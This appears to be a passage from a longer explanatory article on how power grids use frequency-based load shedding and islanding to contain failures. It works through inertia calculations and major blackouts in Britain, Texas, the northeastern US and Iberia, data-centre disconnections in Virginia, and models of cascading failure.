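Crypto venues have no common signal that could make them all halt at once, but a power grid has its frequency, the rate at which its current alternates. This is normally 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and it is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid. It falls when the whole system is short of power, so a relay, a device that opens a switch when a measurement crosses a threshold, can detect the shortage from anywhere on the grid. Load shedding uses many such relays to cut off some customers within a fraction of a second, without a central command.

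### Why the frequency falls when power is short

Most grids can store little electricity, so generators must produce as much as users consume at every moment. In conventional power stations, heavy turbines and generators spin in step with the grid's frequency. When one station fails, users keep drawing the same power, and the remaining machines make up the difference with energy from their rotation. This slows them down, and the frequency falls. If users disconnect instead, the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

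The speed of the fall depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold. Engineers measure this with the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the system's full power. A 30 GW system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds stores 120 gigajoules. If it loses 3 GW of generation, it uses up 3 gigajoules a second, or 2.5% of the store. Rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so losing 2.5% of the energy slows the machines by about half that percentage, 1.25%, and 1.25% of 50 Hz is 0.625 Hz. In general, the initial rate of fall is

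df/dt = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size),

which here gives (3 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds. With half the inertia it takes 0.8 seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through power electronics called inverters, which add no inertia unless their owners program them to imitate it. Grids that replace conventional power stations with these sources therefore tend to have less time to respond.

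### Cutting customers in stages

Operators keep enough spare capacity to replace the largest single unit that might fail, and generators holding that reserve raise their output within seconds as the frequency drops. Load shedding is for larger losses. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the country's first relays act at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz and disconnect only pumping stations, which lift water into reservoirs and can stop without much harm. Other customers are disconnected in six steps between 49 and 48 Hz. The relays have to finish before the frequency falls much below 47.5 Hz, because generators may then disconnect to protect their turbines, which deepens the shortage.

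Each relay also waits briefly before it acts, so a momentary dip or a faulty measurement doesn't black out a town. That delay matters more when inertia is low. Suppose the 30 GW system has relays set to 49, 48.85 and 48.7 Hz, each of which cuts 1.5 GW of demand after 0.2 seconds. The table shows what happens after a loss of 3 GW if generators don't change their output.

| | Inertia constant of 4 seconds | Inertia constant of 2 seconds |
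| --- | --- | --- |
| First block cut | After 1.80 seconds, at 48.88 Hz | After 1.00 second, at 48.75 Hz |
| Second block cut | After 2.08 seconds, at 48.79 Hz | After 1.12 seconds, at 48.68 Hz |
| Third block cut | Not needed | After 1.28 seconds, at 48.68 Hz |
| Total demand cut | 3 GW | 4.5 GW |

In both cases, disconnecting two blocks is enough to balance the system. With low inertia, however, the frequency passes the third threshold before the second block has disconnected, and customers using 1.5 GW lose power unnecessarily. The resulting surplus makes the frequency rise at 0.625 Hz per second. If generators can't reduce their output fast enough, some may trip because the frequency is too high. Disconnecting too little demand is usually worse, because the frequency keeps falling until generators disconnect.

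Rooftop solar makes it harder to disconnect the right amount of demand. At midday, a neighbourhood's panels can produce more power than it uses and send the surplus to the grid, so disconnecting it then increases the shortage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation into the 2025 Iberian blackout, says the investigators recommended "reverse-power blocking", which stops a relay from disconnecting a line that is supplying power.

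### Great Britain in 2019

On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection dealt with the fault correctly, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW of output and part of a gas power station shut down. Small generators producing roughly 500 MW in total also disconnected, because the disturbance triggered protection meant for when they are separated from the main grid. Within 76 seconds the system had lost about 1,700 MW, but its reserve was only 1,000 MW.

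The reserve had run out and the frequency was falling. At 48.8 Hz the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. The frequency returned to 50 Hz in under four minutes, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. This is good evidence that load shedding worked, because engineers can calculate fairly well how the frequency would have moved if the demand had stayed connected. A similar calculation is harder to make for a stock market crash.

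The worst disruption was on the railways. About 60 trains of a recent design shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, although the railway still had power. Drivers could restart roughly half of them, but the rest needed a technician with a laptop, and some passengers were stuck for hours. Britain starts cutting off customers at 48.8 Hz, so any shortage severe enough to trigger load shedding would have stopped these trains first, even if the load shedding then saved the grid.

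### Texas in 2021

The Texas shortage of February 2021 developed slowly enough for people to respond. A winter storm had frozen power stations and gas wells, and at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February the grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering utilities to cut off customers. Generators kept failing, and the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, where many power stations disconnect automatically after nine minutes. It reached a low of 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz that would have triggered the first automatic relays. ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts by about 2 a.m., and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

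If the power stations had disconnected, the whole grid might have collapsed, and restarting it could have taken days or weeks. The cuts very probably prevented that. But the shortage continued, so the cuts went on for almost three days, reaching 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold, though the cuts did not cause all of them.

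Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody would be without power for long. But they exempted lines that served hospitals and other essential users, as well as many of the lines reserved for automatic load shedding. The required cuts were so large that few other lines were left to rotate. Some cuts also hit gas wells and pumping equipment that supplied power stations, which left generators with less fuel. Load shedding limited how far the accident spread, but the harm depended heavily on how long people went without heat.

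### Too little, too late in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the alarm system in a utility's control room failed, so operators did not realise they were losing lines. Between about 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Their load moved to other lines, which then overloaded. At 4:06 p.m. another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

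The joint American and Canadian investigation estimated that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. Operators did not order this cut, and the area had no automatic scheme to make one when voltage fell. Frequency relays did not help at this stage, because Ohio was connected to a vast system with no overall shortage of power, so its frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. The relays cut off customers later, after the grid had begun to break apart, but several areas had already lost too much generation.

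Frequency is the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. According to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026), voltage trouble therefore tends to stay local, whereas a frequency disturbance spreads through the whole system. This makes a frequency relay good at detecting a general shortage of power but poor at detecting a local problem that has not yet caused one. Cutting demand also tends to raise voltage, which would have helped in Ohio, where voltage was low, but not in Spain 22 years later, where it was too high.

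### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Forty-nine experts from grid operators, regulators and other European bodies investigated and published their final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to excessive voltage and calls it the first of its kind.

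The sequence is hard to follow without knowing about reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between equipment and an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage around it when it absorbs reactive power and raises the voltage when it produces it. Most motors absorb reactive power. A long transmission line absorbs it when heavily loaded but produces it when lightly loaded.

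About half an hour before the blackout, at 12:03, power flows began to oscillate, and they did so again at 12:19. Operators followed their agreed procedure, reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. This stopped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Staff had to switch these devices by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had asked for another gas power station to help control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

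| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, some small generators disconnect, and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
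| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid collapses |

Under Spanish rules, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that the 500 MW reduction in output in the last minute cut this absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars until their transformer tripped. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage there then rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Each later disconnection raised the voltage in the same way and caused more plants to disconnect. Conventional power stations should have counteracted the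 rise, but several absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected.

Load shedding operated during the last five seconds. Red Eléctrica reports that the relays cut about 2,600 MW of pumping and 1,402 MW of large customers connected directly to the transmission grid, in addition to customers on local networks. According to Power Magazine, the grid had lost a little over 2,500 MW of generation before load shedding began. The relays therefore cut more demand than the generation lost by then, which might well have been enough if no more generation had been lost. But generators kept disconnecting because of high voltage, creating new shortages as fast as the relays removed the old ones. The separation from France, an example of islanding, meant that Iberia had to balance supply and demand on its own while this was happening.

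The investigators found that load shedding met its requirements, and that more inertia would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's because generators were disconnecting too fast. According to their simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Restoring supply took up to 16 hours in Spain and up to 12 in Portugal.

### Whether load shedding made the collapse worse

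Load shedding almost certainly raised the voltage further, because disconnected customers no longer absorb reactive power and the lines that supplied them carry less current. ENTSO-E's diagram of root causes includes a further loss of absorption by "load & generators" during the collapse. Red Eléctrica says outright that load shedding increased the voltage and spread the problem into the northern half of the country, where fewer plants had disconnected. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by a power engineer at Imperial College London, describes the same feedback loop. The Spanish government's report says only that load shedding may have contributed, according to Enlit, an energy industry news site.

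Red Eléctrica has an interest in the verdict, since Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against it in April 2026. But blaming load shedding does not obviously help a company that is responsible for the grid's defences. Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, say that excessive voltage was already widespread before load shedding began, and about 2,000 MW had tripped in the three large events by then. The grid would probably have collapsed even without the extra voltage from load shedding. The best way to check would be to simulate the same seconds without load shedding, but nobody appears to have published such a simulation.

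### Measuring the wrong quantity

Load shedding worked better in an earlier accident on the same peninsula because the cause was different. On 24 July 2021, a fire in southern France disabled power lines and separated Iberia from the rest of Europe. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, traced the accident to poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator. Iberia suddenly lost its imports, the sort of shortage that frequency relays are meant to correct. Load shedding cut off some customers, the frequency recovered, and most of Iberia kept its power. In 2025, voltage problems had been disconnecting generators for more than 20 seconds before a shortage of power appeared.

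A useful automatic response would have switched on reactors or made generators absorb more reactive power. Load shedding could not have reduced the voltage, even if voltage relays had triggered it. An automatic response also has to measure voltage in the right place. At Granada, the transformer tripped after a relay on the side away from the main grid detected too high a voltage, while the main grid's voltage was still within its limits. Operators watching the main grid could not see how close some plants were to disconnecting.

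High voltage caused the blackout of 28 April 2025, but the official scale for grid incidents registered no high-voltage violation in Spain. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage from the final report, according to which voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds.

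The investigators recommended automatic switching of reactors and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage. Albustami and Taha propose a program to find danger earlier. It calculates whether a possible event, such as the loss of one plant, would push the voltage at any other plant's relay across its threshold before the grid's controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second plant to trip in the period studied. This is promising, but a grid operator would need to know the relay settings of many privately owned plants, and the investigation found that such information was often missing.

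### When equipment protects itself at the grid's expense

The Iberian cascade spread through devices meant to prevent damage. Generator owners have reason to set these devices to disconnect early, because disconnecting too late may leave them with expensive equipment to replace, while disconnecting too early loses them some sales and mostly harms others. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules. Some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief rise in voltage pass.

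One plant's setting can determine whether a cascade starts. Suppose five plants disconnect at 423, 429, 435, 441 and 447 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage at the others by 6 kilovolts. The grid is at 418 kilovolts when another plant fails, raising it to 424. The first of the five disconnects and raises the voltage to 430, which disconnects the second, and so on until all five have disconnected. If the first plant had been set at 425 instead of 423, none of them would have disconnected. In a real grid the effect weakens with distance and voltage controls counteract it, but a few badly set relays can still turn a disturbance that most plants would have withstood into a cascade.

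Spain also allowed its main grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe. Its rules required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage, so a grid operating at its permitted limit could be about to lose generators. The investigators recommended that Spain adopt the lower European limit and that operators check generators' protection settings.

The same conflict appeared in Britain in 2019, when small generators disconnected and made the shortage worse, and among trading firms in the Flash Crash. In each case, the damage came from many owners or firms using similar rules at the same time. "Ride-through" rules require equipment to stay connected for a specified time at abnormal voltage or frequency, which shifts some of the risk back to its owner. These requirements need limits, because a generator that burns out during one disturbance won't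 be available for the next.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Large users can cause the reverse problem by disconnecting themselves. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in Virginia, in the area with the world's largest concentration of data centres, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected any of them.

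The grid's protection had worked properly. It disconnected the faulty line and then tried several times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. This caused six voltage dips over 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. A data centre's batteries can easily cover such a dip, but many of the data centres were also set to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

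*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation, reports that about 60 points of demand, supplied from 25 to 30 substations, separately dropped between 2 and 85 MW each. No single site would have mattered much, but the timing of the reconnection attempts happened to trigger the same counting rule at many of them. If the utility had waited more than a minute between pairs of dips, the counts would have stayed at two. NERC therefore advised utilities to consider data centres when setting the timing of reconnection attempts.

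The lost demand left the grid with too much power, so frequency and voltage rose. Frequency reached only 60.047 Hz because the eastern American grid is so large, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that produced reactive power. Losing a given amount of demand raises the frequency more on a smaller grid. In the isolated 30 GW system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a loss of 3.8 GW of demand would raise it by about 0.8 Hz in the first second if no generators or loads responded.

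Virginia's grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand two years later. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, reports that a 230-kilovolt line failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well. The net loss was slightly smaller than the two groups' combined use. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes, within the 30 allowed, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

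The second group is the most worrying detail because it shows the start of the Iberian loop, with users disconnecting instead of generators. Each disconnection raised the voltage, which made others more likely to disconnect. The disconnections stopped after two rounds in 2026, perhaps because the grid was strong enough or because few data centres remained near their thresholds. The published account doesn't give the reason. Two events in 2024 and 2025 were much smaller, at about 1,500 MW each by PJM's count, although NERC's chief engineer put the second at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

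Reconnecting large users is also risky, because generators may not be able to keep up if thousands of megawatts of demand return at once. NERC therefore advised operators to agree with large users on how fast those users may reconnect. It later recommended that utilities also install fast monitoring equipment and make sure that large users meet requirements for staying connected during voltage disturbances, as summarised in Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*.

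Voluntary advice did not prevent the 2026 event. Six days earlier, on 16 July, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and other large computing loads. The first standards are due by 31 December 2026, but they will not include minimum requirements for staying connected during abnormal voltage or frequency. PJM expects those in 2027. In the meantime, PJM and the local utility are considering their own requirements, which PJM says need to be in place before new data centres connect.

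## Splitting a power grid into islands

Unlike load shedding, islanding splits the grid to keep a failure in one part from bringing down the next. It kept the Iberian blackout of 2025 from spreading to the rest of Europe. But splitting the grid can also cause an accident, because an island that was importing power runs short as soon as the connecting lines are disconnected.

### Unplanned and planned splits

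Most splits happen in places nobody chose. When a line fails, its power moves to the remaining lines, and relays disconnect any that become overloaded. Many relays also disconnect a line when its voltage is low and its current is high, which usually means a short circuit nearby but can also come from a severe overload. The grid therefore tends to split along its most heavily loaded lines, which are the worst places to cut it.

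For a planned split, engineers decide in advance where to divide the grid, starting with the generators. After a disturbance, generators speed up and slow down slightly, and those connected by strong lines do so together. Engineers try to keep each such group whole, because an island with two groups already falling out of step will probably split again.

Each island must also nearly balance its own supply and demand. The shortage or surplus after a split equals the net flow across the cut just before it, so a good cut has little net flow. Engineers also want the flow on each line across the cut to be small. Suppose a region imports 1,000 MW on one line and exports 900 MW on another. Cutting both leaves it only 100 MW short, but the 900 MW it used to export must now be used inside the region, which may overload lines there.

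Finding the best cut during an emergency is difficult because even 30 substations can be divided into two groups in more than 500 million ways, and there are only seconds to choose during a cascade. Some proposed methods narrow the search by grouping the generators first. It is simpler to fix the cut in advance, as France and Spain have done by installing relays at both ends of every line between them. These relays open the lines when the two sides fall out of step. A fixed cut is fast and predictable, but the size of the resulting shortage depends on how much power is crossing the cut when the lines open.

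### Why direct-current links don't spread frequency trouble

Ordinary lines carry alternating current, and the two ends have to stay in step. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021) gives the approximate power flow as

P = (V² / X) × sin δ,

where V is the voltage, X is the line's opposition to alternating current, and δ is the angle by which one end's cycle runs ahead of the other's. If generators at one end slow down, the angle widens and more power flows towards them. This is how neighbours help each other automatically, and also how trouble spreads.

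Widening the angle between the two sides increases the flow only up to 90 degrees, and beyond that the flow falls. Suppose two identical lines can together carry at most 3,000 MW and are carrying 1,500 MW, which requires an angle of 30 degrees. If one fails, the other can carry at most 1,500 MW, so the angle must widen to 90 degrees to keep the same flow. Any further disturbance then pushes the two sides out of step.

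A direct-current link avoids this. It converts alternating current to direct current at one end and back at the other, at the second grid's frequency. A controller sets the flow, so the two grids don't need to be in step. If one grid's frequency drops, the link keeps delivering the scheduled amount of power, and the other grid is barely affected. The link between Italy and Greece stayed connected throughout the European split of 2006, although its two ends were in different islands with different frequencies.

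However, grids connected this way no longer help each other automatically when one runs short of power. Engineers can program a link to send more power when the frequency at the far end falls, but their settings and the link's capacity limit how much it sends. They can also program it to behave like an ordinary line, as they did with one between France and Spain. If a link fails while carrying 1,000 MW, the importing grid is still 1,000 MW short.

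### Three islands in November 2006

UCTE's *Final Report*, by the association of grid operators that preceded ENTSO-E, describes how the 2006 split began. A German shipyard asked the operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double power line over the river Ems so that a new ship could pass underneath. E.ON Netz planned this with neighbouring operators for the early hours of 5 November, but then moved it to the evening of the 4th and told them only three hours beforehand, too late to reduce the power sold to the Netherlands. Its staff switched off the line at 21:38 without calculating whether the grid could withstand another failure.

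Much of the power moved to a line between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE. The relay at RWE's end was set to trip at 2,100 amperes, and the one at E.ON Netz's end at 3,000. E.ON Netz said its staff did not know about the lower setting, while RWE said it had told them. At 22:10 E.ON Netz's staff rearranged the connections in a substation, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes. Instead, it rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped. Fifteen seconds later, the continental grid had split into three parts.

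The western island, from Portugal to part of Germany, had lost 8,940 MW of imports, about 5% of what it was generating. Its frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds, and load shedding cut off more than 15 million households. Operators and relays disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, nearly twice the lost imports, because the island also lost 10,900 MW of generation. Much of the lost generation came from wind farms and small heat-and-power plants, which usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. About 60% of the island's wind generation disconnected.

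The north-eastern island had the opposite problem, a surplus of more than 10,000 MW, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 Hz. Wind farms producing some 6,200 MW disconnected, which helped to bring it down to 50.3 Hz. Within minutes, their restart rule began reconnecting them automatically even though the island still had too much power, which drove the frequency up again until operators cut the output of other power stations. The third island, in the south-east, was only about 800 MW short, and its frequency fell to about 49.7 Hz.

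Operators rejoined the three islands after 38 minutes. Several attempts failed first, because nobody could see the state of the whole grid. Some local companies also reconnected customers before there was enough power for them.

### Two islands in January 2021

The grid split again at 14:05 on 8 January 2021. Warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had lowered demand in the Balkans while western Europe was cold, so a lot of power was flowing north-west. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), an overload tripped a coupler, which connects two main conductors, at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia. More power lines then tripped, and the grid soon split in two along a boundary from the Adriatic to the border between Romania and Ukraine.

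The north-western island was 5,800 MW short, and its frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in about 15 seconds. French and Italian relays then cut off about 1,700 MW of large industrial users who had agreed to this by contract. Direct-current links brought up to 535 MW of extra power from the Nordic grid and 60 MW from Great Britain. *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), an update from the Polish grid operator PSE, reports that the frequency was within about 0.1 Hz of normal by 14:09. The industrial users had power again by 14:48, and households hardly noticed the split. In the south-east, the frequency peaked at 50.6 Hz, and a Turkish protection scheme disconnected 975 MW of generation to prevent a local blackout.

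The table compares these two splits with the separation of Iberia six months later.

| | 4 November 2006 | 8 January 2021 | 24 July 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imports lost by the island with the largest shortage | 8,940 MW | 5,800 MW | About 2,500 MW |
| Speed of the frequency's fall | Up to 0.12–0.15 Hz per second | 0.06 Hz per second | About 0.6 Hz per second |
| Lowest frequency | About 49 Hz | 49.74 Hz | 48.68 Hz |
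| Highest frequency in an island with a surplus | About 51.4 Hz | 50.6 Hz | 50.06 Hz |
| Demand cut, excluding pumping stations | About 17,000 MW | About 1,700 MW, under contract | 4,872 MW |
| Generation that disconnected | 10,900 MW in the western island | About 5,200 MW in both islands | 3,764 MW |
| Time until reconnection | 38 minutes | About 63 minutes | About 33 minutes |

ENTSO-E's investigators concluded that operators handled the January 2021 split better than the 2006 one, partly because they had learned from the earlier split. The European Union had since made many of the operating rules legally binding, and operators had a shared system showing the state of every national grid. This time, in each island, one operator took charge of the frequency, and Croatia's operator led the reconnection.

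These changes probably helped, but the shock was also much smaller than in 2006. The frequency fell only about half as fast and never came near 49.5 Hz, where many small generators had disconnected in 2006, or 49 Hz, where ordinary customers start losing power. The January 2021 split therefore didn't test whether Europe could now survive one like that of 2006 without a large blackout. About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected even in this mild event, and the investigators expected a much higher share to disconnect in a worse one. Reconnection also took longer than in 2006, although it was less urgent because so few users were cut off.

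Incomplete information sharing between neighbouring operators contributed to both the 2006 and 2021 splits. In 2006, E.ON Netz did not know about a relay setting at a neighbour's substation. In 2021, Croatia's operator had left the Ernestinovo coupler out of the grid model it shared, so the automatic safety calculations did not detect the danger. Investigators again recommended that neighbouring operators exchange their relay settings.

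### Iberia on its own in July 2021

On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France tripped two parallel lines about two minutes apart. After the first trip, operators ordered a cut in exports to Spain from 2,500 to 1,200 MW, but the grid split before the cut took effect. The remaining lines were overloaded, and when one tripped at 16:36:37, the French and Spanish sides of the grid fell out of step. The last line between them opened four seconds later. ENTSO-E's technical report found that the relays France and Spain had installed to separate the two sides in this situation worked as planned.

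The separation affected Iberia more because it was the smaller island. It lost 2,500 MW of imports, about 7% of its demand, and its frequency fell to 48.68 Hz. The rest of the continent had a surplus of 2,500 MW, but ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021) reports that its frequency rose only to 50.06 Hz, with no further consequences.

Load shedding kept the island from collapsing. Relays cut 7,174 MW of demand, of which 4,872 MW was customers and 2,302 MW was pumping stations. This covered the whole shortage of about 6,260 MW, which came from the lost imports and the disconnection of 3,764 MW of generation. But the weakness seen in 2006 remained, as about 755 MW of small generation in Portugal disconnected at 49.5 Hz, half a hertz above the point where the shedding of ordinary customers normally begins.

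The split also caused high voltage in the island, which had lost load and the lines to France. Operators had earlier switched off equipment that would have held the voltage down. About a minute after the split, the voltage near the border reached 451 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt grid. Load shedding could still keep Iberia's grid running that day because the high voltage came after the shortage of power, whereas in 2025 it came first.

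### How many links a grid should have

The three splits show what happens once links break, but not how many links a grid should have. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) addresses this question with a sandpile model, in which grains representing load are dropped on random points in a network. When a point has as many grains as it has neighbours, it topples and sends one grain to each. Those neighbours may topple too, so a single added grain can cause a cascade. A few grains vanish along the way, which keeps the network from filling up.

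One simulation used two networks of 2,000 points each. Every point had three neighbours in its own network and a probability *p* of a link to the other network. As *p* rose from nearly zero to about 0.075, or roughly 150 links, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by about 70%. When *p* rose further, the chance increased again.

The branching process described earlier explains the first part. In an isolated network of this kind, each toppling causes one more on average, so *m* is 1, the boundary at which huge cascades become possible. With *p* at 0.075, each toppling causes about 0.98 further topplings in the same network and 0.02 in the neighbouring one. Most cascades are small, so the neighbour usually absorbs the load it receives. With too many links, the load returns to the first network, and the neighbour's own cascades spread there more often.

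The best number of links also depends on which cascades matter and to which network. Links make small cascades more common, so an operator concerned only with those should keep its network isolated, although its largest cascades will then be worse. Across both networks together, the largest cascades grow as links increase, mainly because each new link adds capacity and therefore load. Moving existing links instead of adding new ones removed most of this growth. No single number of links is best for both of two unequal networks. In one simulation, the weaker network did best with *p* at about 0.05 and the stronger at about 0.3.

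Brummitt and colleagues mean their result partly as a warning about new long-distance lines, but it is a weak basis for advising any particular grid. In the model, sand moves only to a neighbour, whereas power from a failed line spreads at once over every remaining path. The model also assumes *m* = 1 for every network, which may not be true of real grids. The two real American grids they examined had 439 and 504 points and only eight links between them. With so few links, adding more helps in the model, and doubling them reduced the largest simulated cascades in one grid. The model's links are also permanent, so it does not test islanding, which aims to keep the benefit of links on ordinary days and cut them when trouble starts.

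In *Does Size Matter?* (2014), Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson used a model with simplified electrical flows instead of sand. They found that there appears to be a best grid size, at which the benefits of being larger balance the risk of larger failures. Iberia's experience in July 2021 fits the idea that size has benefits, since the same lost flow was an emergency for the small island but a minor event for the large one.

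### When preventing small blackouts may cause large ones

In 2003, Carreras and colleagues warned that preventing small blackouts can make large ones more frequent. This applies to nearly every breaker in a grid. In their model, slowly growing demand pushes the lines towards their limits, and each blackout prompts engineers to strengthen the lines involved, which restores spare capacity. If some measure prevents the small blackouts, fewer upgrades follow and the grid runs closer to its limits. Similarly, putting out every small forest fire leaves more wood for a big one. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* describes how failures cascade: overloaded lines fail at random, and the program recalculates the flows, then finds the cheapest way to supply whatever demand can still be met.

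The branching process shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a grid has 700 initial failures a year and an *m* of 0.8. Each initial failure leads to an average of 5 failures, including itself, and about one a year grows into a cascade of more than 100 failures. A new safeguard then halves the initial failures to 350, but the grid gradually uses up its spare capacity and *m* rises to 0.95. Cascades of more than 100 failures now happen about 14 times a year, and total failures double from 3,500 to 7,000 a year. These figures are invented, and a real grid might lose far less of its spare capacity, or none.

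Several simulations give good support to part of the mechanism. In *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016), the risk of a large blackout fell as lines got more spare capacity. But higher demand does not always raise the risk. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) found that in a model of the Polish grid, the risk fell at very high demand, because operators then had to use more power stations close to customers and less power travelled over the vulnerable long lines.

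It is much harder to show that real grids drift towards their limits because small blackouts are rare. Carreras and Dobson pointed to the heavy tail of blackout sizes, which their model reproduces, but other mechanisms could produce it too. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces it to the sizes of cities. When a grid breaks up, the shortage in an island depends mostly on its largest city, and a few cities are enormous. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, examined 19 years of North American blackouts and doubted that a self-organising process like the sandpile describes them. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* shows that the distribution of sizes depends on the lines' spare capacity and the rules for how they fail, so a heavy tail alone can't identify the cause.

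European operators said after 2006 that they were running the grid closer and closer to its limits. They blamed growing trade in electricity, wind farms far from customers and the difficulty of getting permission for new lines, not a shortage of small blackouts.

Other pressures help preserve a grid's safety margin. European operators follow the "N-1" rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single line or generator. The rule preserves some margin even after years without a blackout, but it depends on operators doing the calculation, which E.ON Netz skipped in 2006. Engineers can also learn from near misses, whereas the model assumes they learn only from blackouts. The January 2021 split had no major effect on consumers, yet ACER's *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident of 8 January 2021* (2021) lists 22 recommendations from the investigation.

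The warning therefore doesn't seem to justify allowing small blackouts, but it is a good reason to measure spare capacity after installing a new safeguard and to check that nobody is loading the lines more heavily because of the added safety.

### What islands cost

Permanent islands would need far more spare generation than a connected grid. Continental Europe plans for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW and shares the reserve for it among countries in proportion to their size. *Analysis and Simulations of the Primary Frequency Control during a System Split* (Ippolito, Musca and Zizzo, 2021) puts the combined share of Spain and Portugal at 10.74%, or about 320 MW. If Iberia were always separate and its largest likely loss were 1,000 MW, it would need about three times that reserve. Ten such islands would together need 10,000 MW.

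They would also lose the automatic help they now get from neighbours. In September 2017, the loss of 1,000 MW of generation in Switzerland lowered Europe's frequency by about 0.045 Hz. Switzerland's share of the joint response is 2.34%. With that share alone, its frequency would have fallen by nearly 2 Hz, and load shedding would have begun long before it fell that far.

A grid that splits only in an emergency avoids the cost of permanent extra reserves, but it may have too little in reserve when it does split. The reserve covers 3,000 MW, and the western island in 2006 lost almost three times that. A split also prevents one island from using another's surplus when it needs it most. While the western island was cutting off 15 million households, the north-eastern one had more than 10,000 MW it couldn't use. Ippolito and colleagues expect the problem to grow because countries now trade more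 power, so a split interrupts larger flows.

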